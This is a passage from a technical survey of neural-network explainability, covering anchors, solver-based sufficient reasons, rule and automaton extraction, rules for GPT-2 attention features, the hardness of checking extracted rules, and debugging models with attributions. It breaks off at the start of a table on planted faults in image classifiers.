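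With a threshold of 90%, the search would have stopped at "many" and left out "how", which the network also needs. Precision also depends on which questions people ask. If all eight combinations of the three words were equally common, the precision of "many" would be only 50%.

In practice there is no complete table, so the method estimates precision from samples. It keeps drawing samples for the rule that looks best and its strongest rival until it can tell with enough confidence which is more precise. The full version keeps ten candidate rules at each step instead of one, and returns the anchor with the highest coverage. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the default software instead looks for the shortest anchor, because coverage can take a lot of computation and short anchors tend to cover more.

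Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors for a small neural network on new examples from three datasets. Average precision was 95.6% for predicting income, 93.4% for predicting whether released prisoners would be rearrested, and 96.7% for predicting bad loans. Average coverage was only 7.6%, 1.1% and 16.6%, respectively. Inputs near a decision boundary need especially narrow anchors. For example, a model gave one person a 57% chance of a high income, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, from a dataset with twelve features.

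In a user study, 26 students predicted a model's outputs on new inputs, with the option of answering "I don't know". On the income data, students who had seen one anchor were right on 100% of the predictions they made, while those who had seen one explanation from LIME, which fits a linear model near the input, were right on 68.3%. But the anchor group made predictions for only 43.1% of inputs, against 89.2% for the LIME group. After two explanations, the groups were about equally accurate, at 87.4% with anchors and 89.9% with LIME. Anchors therefore seem to help mainly by showing people when an explanation doesn't apply.

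### Reasons without exceptions

An anchor allows exceptions, so it doesn't guarantee the model's prediction. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) give an example in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, from a boosted-tree model that classifies animals. The anchor for a pit viper was "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, so it is a reptile". A toad in the same dataset also meets these conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. They also searched the whole input space for exceptions to the anchors on five datasets. They found at least one for more than 99% of anchors on two datasets, more than 80% on two others, and 3% on the fifth. These results are consistent with the definition of an anchor, because many of the exceptions may be inputs that never occur.

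A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. For the pit viper, one such set is no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and Shapley values can rank relevant features below irrelevant ones.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, showed how to find sufficient reasons for neural networks. Their algorithm starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For "how many townships":

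1. Free "how". The question "many townships" scores 0, so the prediction can change. Keep "how".
2. Free "many". The question "how townships" also scores 0. Keep "many".
3. Free "townships". Every question with "how" and "many" scores 0.9. Drop "townships".

In a real network, each check covers far too many inputs to try them all, so a program called a solver works with equations and inequalities instead. Each layer's weighted sums become linear equations, and each ReLU becomes a choice between two cases, on or off. The solver then looks for a counterexample, an input that has the fixed values but gets a different prediction. If it proves that none exists, the fixed features are sufficient.

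The algorithm can't test the features separately and free all those that pass. In the OR network, either word can be freed, but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes such features as "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical". The final set therefore depends on the order of testing. It is minimal, meaning no feature can be removed from it, but a different order might have led to a smaller set.

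Even one check is difficult, because in the worst case the number of combinations of ReLU cases doubles with each unit. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still and can take exponentially many checks. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, attribute this extra difficulty to interactions between features. In a network that adds up a separate function of each feature, freeing a feature can lower the score by at most a fixed amount. If the score is 1.0 above the threshold and four features could lower it by 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, freeing the first two leaves the other two as a smallest sufficient set. With interactions, the possible loss from freeing one feature depends on which others are free. Refaeli and colleagues proved that the problem becomes as hard as for general networks even when each interaction involves only a small,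 fixed number of features.

### How large a network solvers can handle

For images, the guarantee is usually much weaker than "whatever values the others take", because the free pixels may change only slightly. Boumazouza and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. Their method, FAME, first uses fast approximate bounds to free many pixels at once, then passes the rest to an earlier tool, VeriX+. The table shows the average number of pixels in an explanation and the time it took:

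| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

FAME was faster on three of the four networks, but its explanations were not always smaller (see the third row). The researchers also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network, on small colour photographs.

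Other methods save time by simplifying the problem. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges neurons to get a smaller network, built so that any set of features proved sufficient for the smaller network's prediction is also sufficient for the original's. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) fixes some internal units in the on or off state they have for the input being explained, which leaves the solver fewer cases to check. The conditions in its explanations can also relate features, such as requiring one to exceed another. These explanations remain large and complex, so people need further software to visualise them.

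De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, report results for a network with 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters, which its developers had trained to make such proofs easier. The network still has less than a four-hundredth of the parameters of Steerling-8B. Finding an ordinary sufficient set took an average of about four hours per digit and more than seven hours per colour photograph, with three images of each kind. For digits, the set contained 452 of the 784 pixels. The solver ran out of time on each of those pixels without finding a counterexample, so many of them may be unnecessary.

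De Palma and colleagues therefore separate the pixels for which the solver finds a counterexample from those where it times out. They let the undecided pixels vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. This cut the time per digit to about 74 minutes and divided the explanation into 207 pixels with a counterexample and 249 undecided ones. For one digit, the pixels with a counterexample outlined a recognisable change into another digit, whereas the ordinary explanation covered too much of the image to be informative.

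## Rules that describe a whole network

Anchors and sufficient reasons each start from one prediction. Other methods extract a set of rules that covers every input, so that someone can read the network's behaviour as a whole. Decompositional methods write rules for the network's units from their weights or activations, then combine them. Pedagogical methods feed the network inputs and fit rules to its outputs, without using its internals. El Mekkaoui and colleagues put methods that mix the two in a separate group, called eclectic.

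### Reading a rule from a unit's weights

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, work through a unit Z with seven inputs that are each true or false. The unit turns on when the weights of its true inputs add up to more than 10.9. Inputs A, C and F have weights of about 6, and B, D, E and G have weights of about 1. Their method turns this into a rule as follows:

1. Group the inputs with similar weights and give each input its group's average. A, C and F get 6.1, and the others get 1.1.
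2. Drop any group that can't change the result. If only one of A, C and F is true, the sum is at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is too low. If two are true, it is at least 12.2, which is enough. The four small inputs therefore never matter.
3. Retrain the thresholds with the weights fixed, because averaging and dropping can change when a unit turns on.
4. Write out what remains: IF at least 2 of {A, C, F} are true, THEN Z.

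This is an M-of-N rule. It becomes an AND when M equals N and an OR when M is 1. With a threshold of 10.4 instead of 10.9, step 2 would have kept the small inputs, since one large input and all four small ones reach 10.5.

The older subset method lists every smallest combination of inputs that passes the threshold. For Z it finds three rules (A and C, A and F, C and F), but the lists grow quickly. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, give the example of a unit that turns on when

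5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10

Three M-of-N rules describe it: 2 of the first group, or 1 of the first and 2 of the second, or all of the second. Describing it with AND alone takes 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 rules.

The method assumes that every unit is almost fully on or off, and that each hidden unit has a meaning that can serve as its name in a rule. To give the hidden units these meanings, Towell and Shavlik built each network from biologists' rules about DNA and then trained it. They acknowledged that networks with an arbitrary starting structure violate the assumptions.

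On two DNA tasks, the M-of-N rules classified new sequences about as accurately as the networks did. Fidelity on the training examples was 93% for one task and 99% for the other. But on the examples that the network got wrong, the rules agreed with it only 31% and 10% of the time, so someone looking for the network's mistakes would have found few of them in the rules. (The 99% must be slightly too high, because on the second task the rules agreed with the network on only 98% of the examples it got right.)

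### TREPAN: asking the network for answers

TREPAN, the algorithm of Craven and Shavlik, needs no access to the weights. It produces a decision tree, in which each test leads either to another test or to an answer, so every path from top to bottom is a rule. It works like this:

1. Run the network on the training examples and replace their labels with the network's answers.
2. Pick the end of a branch to extend, starting with an empty tree. The best candidate has the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there and fidelity covers only those inputs.
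3. Generate random inputs that satisfy all the tests on the way to that point, and ask the network to label them. Continue until there are at least 1,000 examples, including the training examples that arrive there.
4. Find the single condition that best separates the network's answers. Then try adding further conditions to make an M-of-N test, each time either keeping M or raising it by one.
5. Close a branch when it is very likely that at least 95% of the inputs arriving there get the same answer. Stop altogether when the tree has 15 tests.

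For the toy question classifier, which needs both "how" and "many", step 4 might start with "many". Adding "how" gives either "1 of {how, many}" or "2 of {how, many}". The second separates the answers perfectly, so the tree is complete after one test.

An ordinary tree algorithm has fewer examples at each level down the tree, so it often chooses the lower tests badly. TREPAN can always generate more examples for the network to label. But it draws each feature separately from that feature's own distribution, so many of these examples may combine values that never occur together. Shapley values computed with independent draws have the same weakness.

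| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Tests in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the networks had at most one hidden layer of 40 units, but the comparison on protein-coding DNA is still instructive. A standard tree trained directly on the data had 155 tests and was right 90.3% of the time, while TREPAN's tree had ten tests and was right 91.4% of the time.

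### Why rule sets grow with depth

DeepRED extends the decompositional approach to networks with several hidden layers. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes how the method explains each layer in terms of the one before it and then merges the results. DeepRED first fits a tree that predicts the network's output from the last hidden layer, which gives rules such as "IF h₁ > 0.5 AND h₂ > 0.3, THEN yes". It then fits a tree for each condition in these rules, using the activations of the previous layer, and replaces the condition with the resulting rules.

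The substitution makes the number of rules grow very quickly. Suppose every condition needs three rules with two conditions each. A rule with two conditions then becomes 3 × 3 = 9 rules with four conditions each. One layer further down, each of those becomes 3⁴ = 81 rules, for a total of 729. After a third layer, there are 4,782,969 rules.

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, a method that avoids this multiplication. ECLAIRE fits rules that predict the network's answers directly from each hidden layer. For each rule, it then fits a tree that predicts from the inputs whether the rule's whole condition holds. If two rules need three input rules each, the result is 3 + 3 rules, not 3 × 3. The final rules vote on the answer. ECLAIRE's running time grows polynomially with the amount of data and the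 size of the network, whereas that of DeepRED and its successor REM-D grows exponentially.

They compared the three methods with a plain tree fitted to the network's answers. The table gives fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets:

| Task | Plain tree | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 53% (1) | 88.1% (9,150) | 88.2% (3,337) | 91.4% (87) |
| Breast tumour subtype | 93.0% (22) | 92.3% (4,141) | 92.3% (1,573) | 94.7% (48) |
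| Particle physics, MAGIC | 85.4% (58) | 81.0% (5,143) | 81.1% (3,617) | 87.4% (396) |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 94.1% (151) | 86.4% (263) | 87.3% (1,183) | 94.6% (1,485) |
| Recognising 26 letters | 60.3% (468) | 4.1% (16,203) | 4.0% (13,144) | 55.7% (1,219) |

Looking inside the network helped a lot on XOR, where the label depends on whether exactly one of the first two inputs is above 0.5. Neither input alone predicts the label, so a tree that adds one condition at a time finds no useful first test. On the real data, ECLAIRE gained at most two percentage points over the plain tree and used two to ten times as many rules. On MiniBooNE, it needed more than 1,300 extra rules to gain half a point of fidelity. The plain tree seems the better starting point for most tabular data.

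Some of ECLAIRE's rules are dispensable. Extracting rules from half the training data roughly halved their number and lowered fidelity by no more than half a point. On the letters, though, even a version that also used the input layer and had 1,842 rules still agreed with the network only 64.7% of the time.

### Finite automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a hidden state, so a finite automaton suits it better than rules about fixed inputs. An automaton has a limited number of states, and each of its rules has the form "IF the state is 1 and the next symbol is a, THEN move to state 2". It accepts a sequence if the last symbol leaves it in one of a chosen set of states.

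Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav showed how to extract such a machine in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). They used L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns from a teacher, here the network, by asking whether the teacher accepts a given sequence (a membership query) and whether a proposed automaton is right (an equivalence query). Suppose a network accepts sequences of a's and b's in which the number of a's is divisible by three:

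1. Membership queries show that the network accepts the empty sequence and "b", and rejects "a", "aa" and "ab".
2. Two states are enough to explain this, so L\* proposes an automaton that accepts a sequence only if it has no a's.
3. The equivalence query returns a counterexample, "aaa", which the network accepts.
4. The sequences "a" and "aa" had shared a state because the network rejects both. But one more a turns "a" into a rejected sequence and "aa" into an accepted one, so L\* gives them separate states. The new automaton has three states and is correct.

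Membership queries are easy because they only require running the network, but equivalence queries are generally intractable. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) explains how Weiss and colleagues approximated them. They divided the space of hidden states into regions, treated each region as one state, and used a single sample from each region to find which region each symbol leads to. This gives a second, rough automaton to compare with the proposal. When the two give different outputs for a sequence, the network's output shows which is wrong. Either the proposal was wrong and the sequence is a counterexample, or the regions were too coarse and need splitting.

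According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the process ends when the two automata agree or it reaches a set limit. Agreement is good evidence, but not proof, that they match the network, because both could differ from it on a sequence that neither comparison produced. Finite automata also cannot do some tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance at every possible depth. The 2024 paper applies the approach to transformers and extracts Moore machines, automata that produce an output in each state.

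### Rules for attention features in GPT-2

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, argue that attention permits patterns that such traditional forms can't capture. They extract rules for the SAE features of individual attention heads in GPT-2 small. A head's output at the current position t is a weighted sum over the positions i up to t:

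y = Σᵢ aᵢ W_V xᵢ, where aᵢ is proportional to exp(x_tᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the activation vector at position i, and the W's are the head's weight matrices. Write each xᵢ as a sum of SAE features, Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ)dₖ, with activations fₖ and directions dₖ. If u is the direction used to read an output feature from y, that feature's activation becomes

ReLU(Σᵢ aᵢ Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) × value(k)), with value(k) = dₖᵀ W_Vᵀ u

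The exponent that determines the attention weights splits up in the same way, into terms f_q(x_t) × fₖ(xᵢ) × attn(q, k), with attn(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dₖ. A high attn(q, k) means that feature q at the current token draws attention to feature k at an earlier one. A positive value(k) means that attending to k raises the output feature. Both scores depend only on the weights, and together they give three kinds of rule:

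- A skip-gram rule applies when both scores are high. One first-layer feature follows the pattern "[If] … [then]", with any words in between.
- An absence rule applies when an earlier token draws attention but has a low or negative value. The output feature then responds only if that token is missing.
- A counting rule applies when the result depends on how often a token occurs. One feature responds more strongly when "games" appears several times.

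The absence rules are the most interesting for debugging. One feature responds to "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless the text contains "twitter". The value of "://" is 0.119 and that of "twitter" is −0.007, so "twitter" barely lowers the feature's activation directly. But "twitter" has a higher attention score, 0.097 against 0.079, and because attention weights add up to 1, it takes attention away from "://". Suppose "://" had 80% of the attention and "twitter" took half of that. The sum inside the ReLU would fall from 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.095 to 0.4 × 0.119 − 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.045. People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and would not find the effect of "twitter" that way.

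With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 earlier-token features with the highest values and, for each of those, the 100 current-token features with the highest attention scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by a gradient. To compute the gradient, they multiplied each pair's attention score by a mask equal to 1 and measured how the output feature responded to small changes in the mask. The gradient ranking applies gradient × input to rules instead of words.

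To test the rules, they sampled 100 output features from each head. For each feature they took the 100 texts that activated it most and 100 random texts that didn't activate it (the appendix gives 150 of each), and held some back for evaluation. The rules predicted that a feature was active if at least one skip-gram pattern matched. About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well. The gradient ranking found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but with more false alarms. In later layers, features needed more rules, and the rules were less accurate.

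Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test is lenient. Random texts rarely resemble the ones that activate a feature, so the test does little to penalize rules that are too broad. Skip-gram rules also leave out suppression. The abstract reports absence rules for over a quarter of first-layer features, while the introduction reports them for over a third, and these rules become more common in later layers. When the researchers added up to four copies of a suppressing word to the start of first-layer examples, each copy lowered the activation further.

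Rules in the first layer refer to actual words, but rules in later layers refer to other features, which need descriptions of their own. Tracing those features back through the layers that process each token separately gives only approximations. The number of rules is also a problem. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the researchers' SAEs have 2,048 features per head. At 100 rules per feature, that is about 29 million rules for a model with 124 million parameters. These rules are more useful for examining one suspicious feature than for explaining the whole model.

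### Evolved rule sets

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses an evolutionary search to find rules that describe small networks. The search starts with 100 rule sets and, over 200 generations, combines and randomly alters those that best match the network's answers. A second version also rewards rule sets with few conditions.

They tested this on three medical datasets, using networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. Each network learned from examples with typical values, and the researchers set aside those with extreme values. The table shows results for the setting that kept the middle 80% of the data:

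| | Breast cancer | Heart disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions, rewarding agreement only | 38.6 | 132.4 | 102.9 |
| Conditions, also rewarding brevity | 1.5 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Accuracy on typical cases: network | 100% | 88.8% | 74.9% |
| Accuracy on typical cases: short rules | 94.7% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| Accuracy on extreme cases: network | 75.9% | 77.7% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy on extreme cases: short rules | 92.5% | 84.8% | 69.8% |

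Most of the conditions in the long rule sets were evidently unnecessary. Kodavanti and colleagues also stress that the rules often beat the network on extreme cases, and suggest that the rules capture more general principles. This makes the rules better classifiers, but they explain the network less well because they disagree with it. On the extreme breast cancer cases, the rules are right 92.5% of the time and the network 75.9%, so they must disagree on at least 16.6% of cases.

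When the original data are unavailable, the method can use the network to label random inputs, then evolve rules from them. Accuracy then dropped, for example from 90.0% to 83.5% on typical heart disease cases. The researchers suspect that the rules copied the network's errors in regions with little training data. If so, the rules would be less useful for classification but more useful for finding those errors.

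### Networks built to be read as logic

Another approach is to train a network whose weights already are a formula. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses units that add up their weighted inputs and a bias and then cut the result off below 0 and above 1. All inputs lie between 0 and 1. If every weight is −1, 0 or 1, with p weights of 1 and n weights of −1, two values of the bias give an exact logical reading:

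- With a bias of 1 − p, the unit is an AND.
- With a bias of n, the unit is an OR.

In both cases, an input with weight −1 is negated in the formula. With two inputs of weight 1, the AND unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the OR unit computes min(1, x₁ + x₂). For inputs from 0 to 1, these are the same AND and OR networks to which Integrated Gradients gives identical credits of ½ and ½ when both words are present. They can be distinguished by their bias, which is −1 for AND and 0 for OR. For values between 0 and 1, the formulas follow Łukasiewicz logic, which allows degrees of truth.

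Other combinations cannot be read directly. A unit with a bias of −1 and three inputs of weight 1 computes "at least 2 of 3", which is neither an AND nor an OR. Such units need an extra rewriting step that may only approximate them. In residual networks, a shortcut adds a layer's input to its output. The unit that does the adding has two inputs of weight 1, so Leandro can prove that it is an AND if its bias is −1 and an OR if its bias is 0.

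It is hard to make the weights whole numbers without ruining the network. Leandro compared three training methods on six small datasets, with ten runs each. The best result came from MONK-3, an artificial task about classifying robots by their appearance. In one run, the network became the formula NOT (body shape OR jacket colour), where the names presumably stand for an octagonal body and a blue jacket. This formula was right on 97.2% of the test set, but the average over the ten runs was 71.4%.

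An incomplete formula explains the remaining 2.8% better than wrong labels in the data, the explanation Leandro gives. An exact reading makes such an omission easy to find. The rule behind MONK-3 also accepts robots with a green jacket and a sword, whatever their body shape, but the formula rejects those with an octagonal body. These are 12 of the 432 robots in the test set, or 2.8%.

Results on real data were poor. On heart disease, no training method averaged more than 60.7% accuracy, the score from always answering "healthy" on that test set. The paper also presents a readable five-variable formula for heart disease, which one run of a training method produced, with 85% accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's table, which lists that method at exactly 60.0% with no variation across ten runs.

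### Checking a rule against the network

The easiest way to check an extracted rule is to generate inputs that satisfy its condition and look for exceptions. If 300 random inputs produce none, one can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 1% of such inputs. Rarer exceptions may still exist, and the bound doesn't apply to inputs drawn from a different source. Ruling out exceptions altogether requires a solver, as in the search for sufficient reasons.

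In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proves that checking whether a rule holds for every input it covers is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A single exception refutes a rule, and running the network once is enough to confirm it. But no known algorithm can prove in reasonable time, for every network, that there are no exceptions. Wurm's proof shows how to turn any logical puzzle of a certain kind into a network that outputs 1 if the inputs solve the puzzle and less than 1 otherwise. The rule "IF all inputs are between 0 and 1, THEN the output is below 1" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check rules could therefore also quickly prove such puzzles unsolvable.

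The result covers simple thresholds on single features, conditions on weighted sums of features, M-of-N rules, and rules stating that the output rises with an input. It is a worst-case result, so a particular network may be much easier to check. Craven and Shavlik mention a 1995 method by Sebastian Thrun for checking M-of-N rules against a network, although Wurm believes nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before.

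Wurm also asks when a set of rules would determine a network's output completely. A finite number of threshold, weighted-sum or M-of-N rules can do this only if the output is constant. For example, if a network outputs its input x, a rule can restrict the output to between 0.2 and 0.3 whenever x is in that range, but other networks with slightly different outputs can satisfy the same rule. Narrower ranges reduce the possible difference but don't eliminate it. Class labels are easier to reproduce than scores. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so a finite set of rules about weighted sums can reproduce its labels exactly, although the set may be enormous.

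### The same answers for different reasons

Fidelity measures only how often the rules and the network give the same answer, so a rule set with high fidelity may still reach its answers differently. In the XOR experiment, the rules from DeepRED and REM-D agreed with the network 88% of the time, but many of their conditions tested the eight inputs unrelated to the label. The network was right 96.6% of the time, so it can hardly have relied much on those inputs. Someone using the rules to check whether the network relied on spurious features would have found several that it probably ignored.

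Measuring fidelity on altered inputs reduces this risk. For example, changing only the eight irrelevant inputs would show whether the rules' answers shift while the network's stay the same. It also helps to report fidelity separately for the inputs the network gets wrong, as Towell and Shavlik did in 1993.

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin went further and argued that people should use models that are readable from the start for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Leandro adopts this argument because an approximation can be systematically wrong in ways its user cannot see. Rules that are themselves the model have 100% fidelity by definition.

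For small tables of data, there is a strong case for using a readable model instead of a network. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved short rule sets directly from the medical data, without a network. On typical cases, these rules came within 2.2 percentage points of the network's accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, and on extreme cases they beat it in seven of nine. A hospital with such data would have little reason to use the network. On letter recognition, however, the network of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues was right 95% of the time, while a decision tree trained directly on the data was right 63.1% of the time and so made about seven times as many errors.

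## Finding and repairing faults in a model

Sundararajan and colleagues found the design flaw in their 2017 chemistry network because IG gave several atoms in the same molecule identical credit, although they were bonded to different atoms. An atom's neighbours should affect its credit, so the researchers examined the network's design and found that it didn't fully combine the features of atoms with the features of pairs of atoms. Any two atoms of the same type, with the same number of bonds of each type, therefore contributed identically, whatever they were bonded to.

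Debugging with explanations generally follows the same course:

1. Attribute some predictions, or extract rules.
2. Look for credit that conflicts with what people know about the task, and form a suspicion about what the network is doing.
3. Confirm the suspicion by changing inputs and running the network again.
4. Repair the data, the training or the network.
5. Test again, using changes that played no part in the repair.

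In the chemistry case, step 3 only required reading the design. Faults from training are spread across the weights, where nobody can read them, so confirming them requires experiments.

### Words that a network ignored

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, ran such experiments on three question-answering systems. The systems are long obsolete, but the experiments are still a good example of how to debug a model. One system answered questions about photographs and was right 61.1% of the time. The researchers used an empty question as the baseline and kept the photograph, so IG divided up only the effect of the question.

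The network correctly answered "very" to the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Only a few words in the question, such as "how" and "bricks", received high attributions. The researchers suspected that the network was ignoring the rest, so they changed some of the other words. The network still answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were and how fast the bricks were speaking.

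To measure this over the whole dataset, the researchers ranked words by how often each got the most credit, then kept only the top-ranked ones in every question. With only the word "color" left, the network kept more than half of its original accuracy. But it kept 44.3% with no question at all, so most of that accuracy comes from guessing from the photograph.

A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers wrote meaningless prefixes out of words that tended to get high credit, and compared them with prefixes made of low-credit words:

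| Prefix | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| All three high-credit prefixes combined | 19% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |
| All three control prefixes combined | 46.9% |

In the combined rows, an answer counts as right only if it stays correct with each of the three prefixes. The controls show that almost any prefix lowers accuracy somewhat, so choosing words by attribution accounts for about 28 of the 42 points lost. Length doesn't explain the difference, even though the high-credit prefixes are longer on average. "In not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, but accuracy differs by 17 points between them.

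The second system answered questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations, and was right 33.5% of the time. For "which nation earned the most gold medals", it chose an operation that takes the first row, and IG gave much of the credit for this choice to "gold". The answer was right only because the table was sorted by rank. Accuracy fell to 23% on tables altered to remove such regularities. Two meaningless phrases chosen by attribution reduced accuracy from 33.5% to 5.6%, and four phrases reduced it to 3.3%. Two control phrases reduced it only to 27.1%.

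The third system found answers in passages of text. Other researchers had already shown that adding a misleading sentence to the passage often fooled such systems. Attributions helped Mudrakarta and colleagues predict when this would work, though far from perfectly. The added sentence fooled the system 37% of the time if it left out a high-credit noun or adjective from the question, and 60% of the time otherwise.

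### Molecules with a known rule

In drug discovery, nobody knows for certain which parts of a molecule should matter, so attributions can't be compared with a known answer as they can for the words in a question. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) therefore wrote 16 rules of their own, such as "contains a fluoride and a carbonyl group", and labelled real molecules as binding or not binding according to each rule. They balanced the data, with 1,200 molecules for every combination of groups present and absent, and trained two kinds of network on each rule.

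To compare the credits with the rule, they introduced a score called the attribution AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen atom in the groups the rule requires has more credit than a randomly chosen atom outside those groups, with ties counting as half. For example, if two atoms in the required groups have credits of 0.5 and 0.1, and three other atoms have 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, the atom in the required groups has more credit in five of the six possible pairs, so the score is 0.83. Random credits would score about 0.5.

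The researchers first reversed the signs of the credits for groups that a rule forbade, because atoms in those groups should count against binding. If a rule required some groups and forbade others, they averaged the two scores. If it allowed alternatives, they used the one with the highest score.

The table shows five of the rules. The prediction score is an ordinary AUC, the probability that the network scores a random binding molecule above a random non-binding one.

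| Rule | Graph convolution: predictions | Graph convolution: credits | Message passing: predictions | Message passing: credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fluoride and alcohol and no alkene | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Unbranched alkane, primary amine and carbonyl, and no ether | 0.996 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

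A low attribution AUC could mean that the network learned the wrong rule or that IG's attributions were wrong. To find out which, the researchers altered molecules. One molecule satisfied the rule that requires an amine, an ether and a phenyl ring, and the network gave it a score of 0.97. But IG assigned some of the attribution to ring atoms that are irrelevant to the rule. The researchers changed those atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but the network gave it a score of only 0.20. They found at least one molecule that the network misclassified in this way for every rule without a high attribution AUC.

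These molecules prove that the networks had not learned the rules, despite almost perfect test results. They are weaker evidence that IG located the faults. The researchers assumed that IG was faithful and didn't report how often changes to low-credit atoms also fooled the networks, which is what the control prefixes measured for questions. A correct network can also have a low attribution AUC, because one atom may be enough to identify a whole group and could get most of the group's credit.

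They proposed the method as a test for real datasets. A chemist who suspects that certain groups make molecules bind to a protein can label the molecules by that hypothesis, train a network on the labels and examine the credits. If the data contain too many coincidences for the network to learn an invented rule, they probably contain too many for the real one. They tried this for the protein ADRB2, with a rule that required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain ending in a charged nitrogen group. The network's predictions were perfect on the test molecules, but the attribution AUC was 0.11, far worse than random. Only the nitrogen group consistently got high credit, and a molecule altered to break the rule still scored 0.995.

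Even an attribution that describes a model correctly can mislead a chemist. In *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, Sundar and Colwell (2020) used simpler models, such as logistic regression and random forests, that take a list of molecular fragments as input. Instead of IG, they used a method that looks for a set of features sufficient to keep the model's score. One of their rules required a benzene ring, an alkyne and a hydroxyl group. The models predicted binding very well, but the attributions tended to miss the benzene ring and include ethers, which aren't in the rule.

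The cause was in the data. The benzene ring was not among the 20 features most correlated with binding, and ethers often occur with benzene rings and alkynes in the database. The researchers used the attributions to the wrong fragments to construct molecules that the models misclassified, so the attributions apparently reflected what the models had learned. A chemist who used them to design a drug would still have worked on the wrong fragments.

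### Planting a known fault

Successful cases like these don't show how often attribution misses a fault. To measure this, researchers plant a fault, confirm that the model has learned it, and check whether the explanations expose it.

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, took sentences from film reviews and removed every negative one that contained the word "movie", so that the word always appeared with a positive label. A model trained on the remaining sentences was right on only 47.5% of test sentences containing "movie", about as often as chance, which shows that it had learned to associate the word with a positive label.

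But fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained the word, so someone inspecting random sentences would need to read about 90 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Many user studies show people only examples that contain the fault, which makes explanations look more useful than they would be in practice.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and tested 15 attribution methods:

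| Fault | How the researchers planted it | What happened to the heat maps |
|---|---|---|
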